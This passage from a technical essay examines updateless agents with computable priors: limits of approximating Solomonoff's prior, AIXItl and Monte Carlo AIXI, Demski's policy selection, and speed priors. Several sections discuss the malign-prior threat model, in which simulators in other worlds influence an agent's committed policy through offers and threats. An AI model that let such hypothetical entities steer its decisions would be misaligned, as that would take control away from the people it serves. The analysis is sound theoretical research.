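For a history with probability $2^{-100}$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the upper bound on the loss is more than $10^{28}$. No loss can exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 in that history, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below $8\times10^{-33}$, even without discounting.

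Such improbable histories are common. If the agent observes one bit it can't predict at every step, each 100-step history has a probability of about $2^{-100}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the upper bound on the loss is 0.68 after six steps and exceeds 1 after seven.

The guarantee looks better to someone who trusts the prior. If we simultaneously improve the policy after every history of a given length, the losses, weighted by probability and discounted, add up to at most $\varepsilon$. After seven steps in the example, the prior probability that the agent stands to lose more than 0.1 is at most 11 percent.

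Leike and Hutter's stricter standard requires a policy to be close to optimal after every history, which would protect the agent in improbable histories too. But such a policy is only limit computable, so the agent can't tell when its answer is final.

On the reference machine built to make nearly optimal policies uncomputable, no computer that has to act by a deadline can meet this standard everywhere. An updating agent also falls short, but it can return to a question after more calculation, so a mistake about a particular program need not last. An agent bound to an early policy repeats the mistake whenever the question comes up.

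### Neth's dilemma

The move to approximations also weakens a common defence of universal priors. Critics complain that the prior depends on the reference machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders reply that forecasters with different machines converge as they see more data, and that computers can approximate the prior. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that these two replies conflict, because computable approximations need not converge.

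The argument that Solomonoff's $M$ is uncomputable, a version of one Hilary Putnam published in 1963, also applies to approximations of $M$. If an approximation is a computable probability distribution over infinite bit sequences, some program produces a sequence to which the approximation gives probability zero. A different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability but give probability zero to another computable sequence.

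For example, suppose one forecaster's search has found a program for the binary digits of π, and the forecaster gives half the weight to that program and half to a fair coin. Another forecaster's approximation contains only the fair coin. After both see ten digits of π, the first is 99.9 percent sure of the π program, and more data will move its predictions further from those of the second, which still gives each next digit a probability of one half and always will.

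Neth draws on a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart. It shows that if one forecaster gives positive probability to something the other rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two of them moving towards complete disagreement as they learn the same things.

A defender could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. That would restore convergence, but it would build in an assumption about the world beyond computability, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. A defender could also reply that the agent's real beliefs are uncomputable and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior when it can only represent and act on a computable one.

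Putnam's argument still applies when the approximation improves on a schedule. A forecaster who searches longer at each step is still following a computable rule, so some computable sequence defeats it. But unlike a forecaster who stops searching too early, this one will eventually find the program for π.

The dilemma is worse for an updateless agent. Data never change its weights, so it can't use the convergence answer even with the exact prior. Its policy depends on the reference machine, the approximation method and when the search stopped. Two agents could use the same reference machine, search through programs in a different order, and commit to opposite policies in the mugging.

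### What AIXItl and Monte Carlo AIXI use as a prior

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) calls practical approximations to AIXI a key area of interest. The two best-known approximations depart from the universal prior in very different ways.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter first considers a mixture of environments whose programs have at most $l$ bits and run within a time limit. Planning with this mixture takes about $2^{l}$ times as long as searching every possible future in one known environment. Hutter sets the idea aside because even the single-environment search is useless in practice. In chess, for instance, a player that searches exhaustively in a reasonable time is very weak.

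AIXItl searches through policies instead. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and a claim about how much reward it will earn from then on. Before the first step, AIXItl checks every proof up to a fixed length and keeps the candidates proven never to claim more than their expected reward under the full universal mixture. At each step it runs all the remaining candidates of up to $l$ bits and takes the action of the one with the highest claim. With $l=100$, that could mean running about $10^{30}$ programs per step.

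AIXItl therefore still judges policies by the full universal prior, but it can use only what it can prove about their value. It passes over a good policy when a high claim about that policy's value can't be justified. Because it selects again at every step, a candidate may also have to continue a strategy that a different candidate started, which Hutter lists as a limitation. An updateless version would avoid this by selecting once, before the first percept. The winning claim would still be only a lower bound on the policy's ex ante value, and wouldn't show how much better another policy might be.

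*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first approximation that was practical to run. It replaces the universal mixture with a mixture of prediction suffix trees. Each tree uses the most recent bits of the history, up to a maximum depth $D$, and predicts the next bit from how often a 1 has followed those bits before. A tree whose code is $L$ bits long has weight $2^{-L}$. The code has a 1 for each branching point and a 0 for each leaf above the maximum depth, so a tree with the code 10100 has weight 1/32.

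Context tree weighting computes the total of the trees' predictions in time proportional to $D$, whereas adding them up one by one would take on the order of $2^{2^{D}}$ steps. The agent then plans by sampling possible futures a fixed number of steps ahead.

This prior favours simplicity but is far from universal. No tree can use a particular bit from more than $D$ bits ago, so the mixture leaves out the program for π and any world where a reward depends on one specific event in the distant past. Veness and colleagues prove that the mixture predicts well if it contains a good model of the true environment.

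Aslanides and colleagues used a uniform prior instead of simplicity weights in most of their experiments, in which agents explored small mazes. In one version, the agent knew the layout and considered every location for the reward equally likely. When it was also uncertain about the layout, it explored more and collected more reward. The agents planned six steps ahead with $\gamma=0.99$, and those six steps account for only about 6 percent of the total discount weight.

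*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) presents Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions, as a way to approximate AIXI by learning instead of exhaustive search. Wyeth and Hutter think the version of AIXI with reflective oracles suggests an effective approximation, but they leave updateless decision theory outside the scope of their paper. All these agents choose again at every step, so their designers have not had to decide which stage of the calculation is binding.

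### Choosing a policy with early beliefs

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a way to make that decision. The method uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. These include statements about what other programs will output. The probabilities act as market prices, set so that no trading algorithm within certain limits on computing time can exploit them indefinitely.

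Let $P_n$ be the inductor's probabilities after $n$ steps. The agent first runs it for a much smaller number of steps, $f(n)$, and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy:

$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\big[U\mid\text{the agent uses }\pi\big].$$

Here a policy is a program that takes $P_n$ as input and returns an action. After choosing a policy, the agent runs the inductor up to step $n$ and takes the action the policy returns. It treats the results of the longer calculation as an updateless agent treats observations, responding to them without letting them change its choice of policy. Occasionally it picks a policy at random to learn about policies it wouldn't otherwise try.

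In the mugging between two programs, an agent could use the first hour's weights to choose a policy of following the later weights, computed over a week. It would do this if it expected the later weights to be more accurate and if nothing predicted its response to them. It could still plan to ignore the later results on other questions, such as Omega's digit.

Suppose that digit takes a million steps to work out and $n$ is a billion. If $f(n)=\sqrt{n}$, the agent chooses its policy after about 32,000 steps, when it still considers both results equally likely. A policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars, so the agent adopts it and keeps to it after learning that it has lost. If $f(n)=n/10$, the agent already knows the result when it chooses, and it refuses. With a larger $f(n)$, the agent loses bargains about everything it has worked out before choosing its policy.

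A large $f(n)$ also causes trouble in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor fills the opaque box if it is at least 95 percent sure that the agent will take only that box. If the agent works out the prediction before choosing its policy, it takes both boxes, and the predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent chooses early enough for the predictor to follow the choice, it does best by taking only the opaque box. Demski also describes an agent whose creator runs it only if it will plant flowers, which the agent dislikes but prefers to not existing. This agent has to choose its policy before it can infer that it exists.

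A small $f(n)$ has the opposite drawback. If $f(n)$ is the base-2 logarithm of $n$, the agent chooses after about 30 steps, when its beliefs may be close to arbitrary. It can accept muggings about digits that are much easier to compute, but it also must take much crazier possibilities seriously. In a later comment, Demski wrote that an AI that is too updateless might give up control to entities we don't think exist, while one that updates too much might miss out on cooperation across the multiverse.

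The early beliefs improve as $n$ grows, but this doesn't determine the right $f$ for any particular decision. Demski calls the method a "dirty hack" and offers no principle for choosing $f$. Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which the agent uses its beliefs after $f(f(n))$ steps to choose how to use its beliefs after $f(n)$ steps. Martín Soto replied that this protects better against learning too much, but gives more influence to the earliest and silliest beliefs. Soto argued that the problem has no general solution, because to pick the right stage, designers would already have to know which information the agent should use. They could know this only by thinking for a long time, which is itself a way of updating, or by being lucky with their prior.

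Some problems may have no good choice of $f$. In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketches a proof that the agent eventually concludes that crossing is always worth 0 and stops crossing except in experiments. A slower $f$ only delays this. Paul Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski agreed that it needed more careful checking.

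The agent must also keep the policy it chose, even if further thought would have produced a better one. It can reconsider only if the original policy calls for reconsideration.

### Shutting out costly worlds

An agent that chooses its policy early must also decide which worlds to evaluate later. A commenter on one of Demski's more recent essays asked whether an updateless agent with a computable approximation to Solomonoff's prior would want to "lock out" hypotheses that need a lot of computation, such as a universe whose inhabitants simulate the agent to influence it. The commenter guessed that the answer depends on the case.

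Ignoring a few unlikely worlds reduces ex ante expected utility only slightly. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the ignored worlds have a total weight of $w$, the best policy for the remaining worlds is within $w$ of the optimum, even if some worlds contain predictors. For a total weight of $2^{-10}$, the loss is less than 0.001. If evaluating those worlds uses resources worth more than that, the agent does better by ignoring them.

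Simulators complicate the calculation because they may respond to the decision itself. Let $c$ be the cost of evaluating their world, $G$ the expected gain from trades with them, and $L$ the expected loss from threats they would make only to an agent that evaluates it. Shutting them out is better if

$$c+L>G.$$

The agent has to estimate $G$ and $L$ from its early beliefs, and it can't estimate them well without doing some of the work it wants to avoid. If it greatly overestimates $G$, it may commit itself to evaluating the simulators' world and accepting their offers.

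Another commenter thought that limited computing power would settle most of these cases. An agent can't analyse a world with vastly more computing power than its own, so the inhabitants of that world have little reason to try to influence the agent. This is plausible if the agent's power stays limited. But simulators who expect its computing power to grow may still make offers that it will be able to work out later, unless it has already committed to ignoring them.

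A general computation limit could also exclude the real world, since simulating our universe from its beginning would take an enormous amount of computation. An updating agent could raise the limit when its forecasts fail. An updateless agent could include the same instruction in its policy, but if those failures have zero probability in every world it counts, the instruction adds nothing to the policy's ex ante value, and the agent would have no reason to prefer it to any other instruction.

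## Speed priors as computable standpoints

Speed priors lower a world's weight gradually as its running time grows, rather than imposing a fixed limit on computation. A computer can also calculate such a prior to any chosen accuracy in finite time and detect when it has done so, which is impossible for the universal prior. An updateless agent would then have a definite prior, and its designers would not have to choose when to stop an endless search.

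### Charging for time

Leonid Levin, one of the founders of complexity theory, proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)\},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$ on the reference machine. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program.

Suppose a 100-bit program prints a string in $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, and a 110-bit program prints it in $2^{20}$ steps, about a million. The universal prior weights programs by length alone, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If each program's score is instead its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps, the shorter program scores 100 + 40 = 140 and the longer one 110 + 20 = 130. If each program has weight 2 to the power minus its score, the longer one now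 has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter one.

The score comes from Levin's search, which runs in phases. Phase $i$ runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, so shorter programs get more time. The 110-bit program finishes in phase 130 and the 100-bit program in phase 140. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the search takes roughly 1,000 times as long to find the shorter program as the longer one.

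Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), turned this search into a prior, which he published separately in 2002 as the speed prior. Schmidhuber imagined someone computing all possible universes by the fastest method, and proposed that everything this method can't compute within $t$ steps should have a total probability inversely proportional to $t$. Each phase therefore gets half the weight of the previous one:

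$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The inner sum covers the programs whose output starts with $x$ by the end of their time in phase $i$.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that uses Levin's score directly:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

They also showed that Schmidhuber's prior is, up to a constant factor, the same sum with $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ in the numerator. Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also has less weight within each phase. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the two programs in the example tie, at 200 + 40 and 220 + 20. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length in $S_{Kt}$, but only as much as adding half a bit in Schmidhuber's prior.

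### What the two priors can predict

Solomonoff's forecaster makes a finite total error on any computable source of data. Filan and colleagues prove something weaker for $S_{Kt}$. Suppose a program can estimate the true probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Let $L_n$ be the expected loss over $n$ predictions of a forecaster who knows the true distribution, with each loss between 0 and 1. A forecaster who uses $S_{Kt}$ loses at most

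$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L_nD_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n),$$

more than that. If the sequence is deterministic, $L_n$ is zero, so the number of errors grows at most logarithmically. The logarithm comes from the time charge. A program that needs $n^2$ steps to print $n$ symbols has lost $2\log_2 n$ bits of weight by then.

Schmidhuber's prior has the same guarantee for deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues leave the question open for random sequences, but suspect that the guarantee fails. The difficulty is that the prior penalizes program length twice. A program that prints $n$ particular coin tosses has to contain them, so they add $2n$ bits to the penalty instead of $n$, and the bound on the loss grows in proportion to $n$.

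The two priors also differ in how long they take to calculate. The times here are upper bounds that depend on the length of the string.

| Prior | Sources it provably learns | Time for any string | Time along a polynomial-time sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_{Kt}$ | Random or deterministic, polynomial time | Doubly exponential | Exponential |
| Schmidhuber's | Deterministic, polynomial time | Exponential | Polynomial |

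After $k$ phases of the search, the remaining phases can add at most $2^{-k}$ to Schmidhuber's sum, but the programs still missing from $S_{Kt}$ can add as much as $2/(k+1)$. To calculate a weight of $2^{-10}$ to within one percent, the method needs 17 phases, or about four million steps, for Schmidhuber's prior. For $S_{Kt}$ it needs 204,800 phases, and the last one alone takes more than $2^{204{,}800}$ steps.

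No algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time for every string. The proof resembles the one that $M$ is uncomputable. If an algorithm could, then a sequence whose every bit is the opposite of the forecast would also be computable in polynomial time. The forecast would be wrong on every bit, but by the theorem it can make only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence.

The advantage for an updateless agent is that the remaining error has a known limit, so the agent's designers can keep searching until no undiscovered program could change a decision, unless the two options tie exactly. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) also finds that, for data drawn from the speed prior, the chance of later finding a shorter description is close to zero.

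### Time limits and cryptography

Much of the recent work sets a time limit instead of penalizing running time. $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (2026) places it between $K$, which ignores running time, and $Kt$, which penalizes it. In the example, if no other program does better, $K^t$ is 110 when the limit is at least $2^{20}$ steps but below $2^{40}$, and 100 when the limit is $2^{40}$ or more.

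*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys when a time-limited version of Solomonoff's method can run efficiently. Conditioning on all the data at once can take time exponential in the length of the program that generated them. A new method divides the data into blocks, gives the machine the earlier blocks as background information, and conditions only on the part of the current block already seen. Its forecasts are accurate for most positions, and it runs in polynomial time if an efficient algorithm can tell strings with short, fast programs from strings with no short program, fast or slow.

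Most cryptographers would expect that condition to fail, because it implies that certain one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, don't exist. Modern cryptography relies on these functions. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) explains that being able to calculate time-limited universal probabilities efficiently is roughly equivalent to one-way functions not existing. Its learning method avoids this calculation by only drawing samples from the distribution.

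*The program is still there* (2026) proves a related limit on search. If one-way functions exist, some $N$-bit strings have fast programs of about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, but no polynomial-time search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of $N/2$ bits for them. For a million-bit string, these lengths are about 1,000 and 500,000 bits.

An agent that has to choose its policy in a reasonable time can therefore miss a world that has a short, fast program and a good deal of weight. Two such agents with the same speed prior could miss different worlds and commit to different policies. The stopping problem is solvable in principle, but designers with ordinary computers would still face it.

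Weights can be calculated exactly for very small programming languages. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) uses a language with five instructions and a halt symbol, and limits program length. It calculates weights with and without a time penalty, and judges language models' predictions against them.

### What the charge does to a commitment

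Suppose that in the mugging between two programs, the description of B, the predictor's world, is 3 bits longer than A's. With $S_{Kt}$, the agent pays as long as B's running time is less than 12.5 times A's. If B is otherwise as fast as A, a predictor that runs the agent's decision procedure once more can at most double B's running time. This adds at most one bit to B's penalty, so the agent still pays. If the agent is a tiny part of its world, the extra run adds almost nothing to the penalty.

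A predictor may not have to run the agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and discards any carry. Simulating one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates, but the same value can be found by adding the starting values of two cells, again without the carry. Predictors with shortcuts like this lose very little weight under a speed prior.

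The penalty on running time also removes a difficulty in the updateless version of AIXI, which may have no best policy under a universal prior. Before a program can look up the policy's action after a history, it must write out that history, which takes at least as many steps as the history has. Under $S_{Kt}$, all computations longer than $n$ steps have a total weight of at most $1/n$. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the policy's instructions for histories longer than $n$ steps can therefore change its ex ante value by at most $1/n$.

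The earlier program checks histories in order and gives a reward of $1-1/n$ if the policy first chooses x at the $n$-th one. A larger $n$ is no longer always better. If the search takes one step per history, $S_{Kt}$ divides the reward by $n$, so the best choice is $n=2$. The bound on late instructions guarantees that a best policy exists in general, because the value of any policy depends almost entirely on finitely many of its instructions.

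It also means that a computer could find a policy within 0.01 of the best, even in worlds with predictors, by considering only computations of at most 100 steps. With Schmidhuber's prior, the search needs only seven phases, which take 1,538 steps to run once. But any world large enough to contain people takes longer to compute than these limits allow, so all such worlds together have less than one percent of the weight. To protect a world with a weight of $2^{-500}$, designers would need a margin below $2^{-500}$ instead of 0.01, and would have to consider computations of more than $2^{500}$ steps.

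The penalty on running time can also limit the influence of very large rewards. Suppose utility is the number of happy people in a world and each of them takes at least one step to simulate. A world with $N$ happy people then runs for at least $N$ steps, so its weight under $S_{Kt}$ is at most $2^{-\ell}/N$. Multiplying by the utility $N$ leaves at most $2^{-\ell}$, and summing over worlds gives any policy an ex ante value of at most 1. This argument doesn't work if the utility is a number that the program prints, because a program can print an enormous number in few steps.

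### Strange worlds and simulators

Most worlds that reward strange conduct still have substantial weight under a speed prior, despite its penalty on running time. In Lizard World, the lizards must predict how the agent would behave on Earth. If that prediction dominates their world's running time, checking a thousand situations instead of one adds about 10 bits to the penalty. Checking the agent's response to every possible 300-bit observation would add about 300 bits, but a small random sample would work nearly as well. Their world may also run much faster than Earth. If it is a million times faster, it gains 20 bits relative to Earth, and the lizards have more influence than under the universal prior.

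Running time matters more for the malign-prior argument. In the earlier example, the simulators' program was 14 bits ahead. It loses that lead if their universe takes over 16,000 times as long to run as ours. If the simulators run every step of our universe and can devote only a billionth of their own universe's computation to it, their program loses about 30 bits and ends up 16 behind.

But running one universe inside another need not be so slow. Schmidhuber points out that if a universe takes little enough computation, its inhabitants could run all computable universes only a constant factor slower than the original computer. If the factor is 1,000, each level of simulation adds a penalty of about 10 bits.

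Simulators can also take shortcuts, because they only need to reproduce what the agent sees. In the discussion *It's the program length that matters not it's time or memory performance*, one participant noted that a prior of this type would heavily favour low-fidelity simulations. Suppose our universe takes $10^{120}$ steps to run up to the present, and the simulators' universe, including a rough imitation of the agent's surroundings, takes $10^{60}$. The speed penalty is about 399 bits for our universe and 199 for theirs, which favours the simulators by about 199 bits. Kosoy therefore had good reason to doubt that penalising slow programs would remove the problem.

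### If real physics is slow

Quantum physics seems to take exponential time to simulate on an ordinary computer. If simulating a system of 300 interacting particles takes $2^{300}$ steps, a speed prior penalizes it by 300 bits. An updateless agent using this prior would then choose its policy mainly for its effects in worlds that resemble ours but are faster to simulate.

The participant who noted the bias towards simulations that take little computation defended the prior on this point. Their measure divides the number of observer-moments in a world by the computing time, and they argued that simulating quantum physics also produces exponentially more observer-moments. The extra observer-moments then offset the extra computing time, as with the happy people. This helps an agent that cares about all those observers, but the full penalty for computing time still applies for an agent that cares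 about a single stream of rewards.

Schmidhuber presented the consequences for physics as predictions. When a neutron decays, for instance, should depend on a short and fast program, not on true randomness. He acknowledged that there was no evidence for this and suggested that perhaps nobody had looked systematically. He also estimated that the probability of our universe lasting $2^n$ times as long as it has so far is at most $2^{-n}$, unless its early history was unusually hard to compute. An updating agent could lose confidence in such physics after observing many decays without finding a pattern, but an updateless agent would keep its original weights however many it observed.

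### Speed on which machine?

Changing the reference machine changes running times as well as program lengths. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) illustrates this with checking whether a string consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. A one-tape machine needs about $N\log N$ steps for a string of $N$ symbols, and a two-tape machine about $N$. For a million symbols, the difference is a factor of about 20, or 4.3 bits. If world B's running time went to such checks and world A's didn't, moving to the one-tape machine would widen their 3-bit gap to 7.3 bits, and the agent would refuse to pay.

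The shift can be larger when one universal machine imitates another with a polynomial slowdown, such as one that squares every running time. Squaring would add 40 bits to the score of the program that takes $2^{40}$ steps, but only 20 to that of the program that takes $2^{20}$. For a universe that takes $10^{120}$ steps, it would add 399 bits. The invariance theorem limits the change in program length to a constant, but the change in the time charge grows with the logarithm of the running time.

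The rate of one bit per doubling is also a choice. At half a bit, the two programs in the original example have equal weight, and at any lower rate the shorter one again has more. For a designer who uses a speed prior, the choice of either rate or machine can determine whether an updateless agent pays.

### Finding the policy

An agent with a computable prior still has to find the best policy. Sunehag notes that AIXI's ideal policy takes no account of the agent's own computation, and that even an environment with a short description can take a lot of computation to predict. A speed prior gives less weight to worlds that take longer to run, but it doesn't account for the time the agent spends comparing policies. There are still far too many policies to compare one by one, and predictors prevent the agent from planning one step at a time instead.

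The agent could search for a good policy program instead of comparing all policies. According to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), universal search takes about $2^{\ell}T$ steps to find a solution with an $\ell$-bit description and a running time of $T$. Levin's $Kt$ minimises the logarithm of this search time. Past data can shorten the description, and saving 20 bits makes the search about a million times faster. The designers of an updateless agent would have to let it use such data in the search without letting them change its prior.

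Favouring fast programs in this search could bring back an unwanted preference for simplicity. The fastest way to handle many different tasks may be a program that itself searches through simple programs, as *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns.

### A hard cut-off instead

Designers could instead count only programs of at most $l$ bits that finish within $T$ steps, and weight them by length alone. Running them all takes on the order of $T\cdot2^{l}$ steps. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a computing time of the same form for AIXItl. Within the limits, running time doesn't affect weight, so B could take 1,000 times as long as A without losing any. A world whose program exceeds either limit gets no weight, whatever is at stake in it. In the original example, limits of 120 bits and $2^{30}$ steps leave only the longer program, and limits of 105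 bits and $2^{40}$ steps leave only the shorter one.

Filan and colleagues compare $S_{Kt}$ with a predictor that Vladimir Vovk proposed in 1989, which also has limits fixed in advance. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time but can fail on sequences that need a larger polynomial than its limit allows. $S_{Kt}$ works for every polynomial but takes far longer to compute.

A cut-off has the advantage of giving no weight to simulators whose universe takes too long to run, however short its program. But if the limits are generous enough to include our universe, they also include any simulators who can imitate it with a short enough program and less computation. If the limits are too tight to include our universe, the agent's policy would ignore what happens here. A speed prior always gives our universe some weight, although at $10^{120}$ steps the penalty reduces that weight by a factor of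 $10^{120}$.
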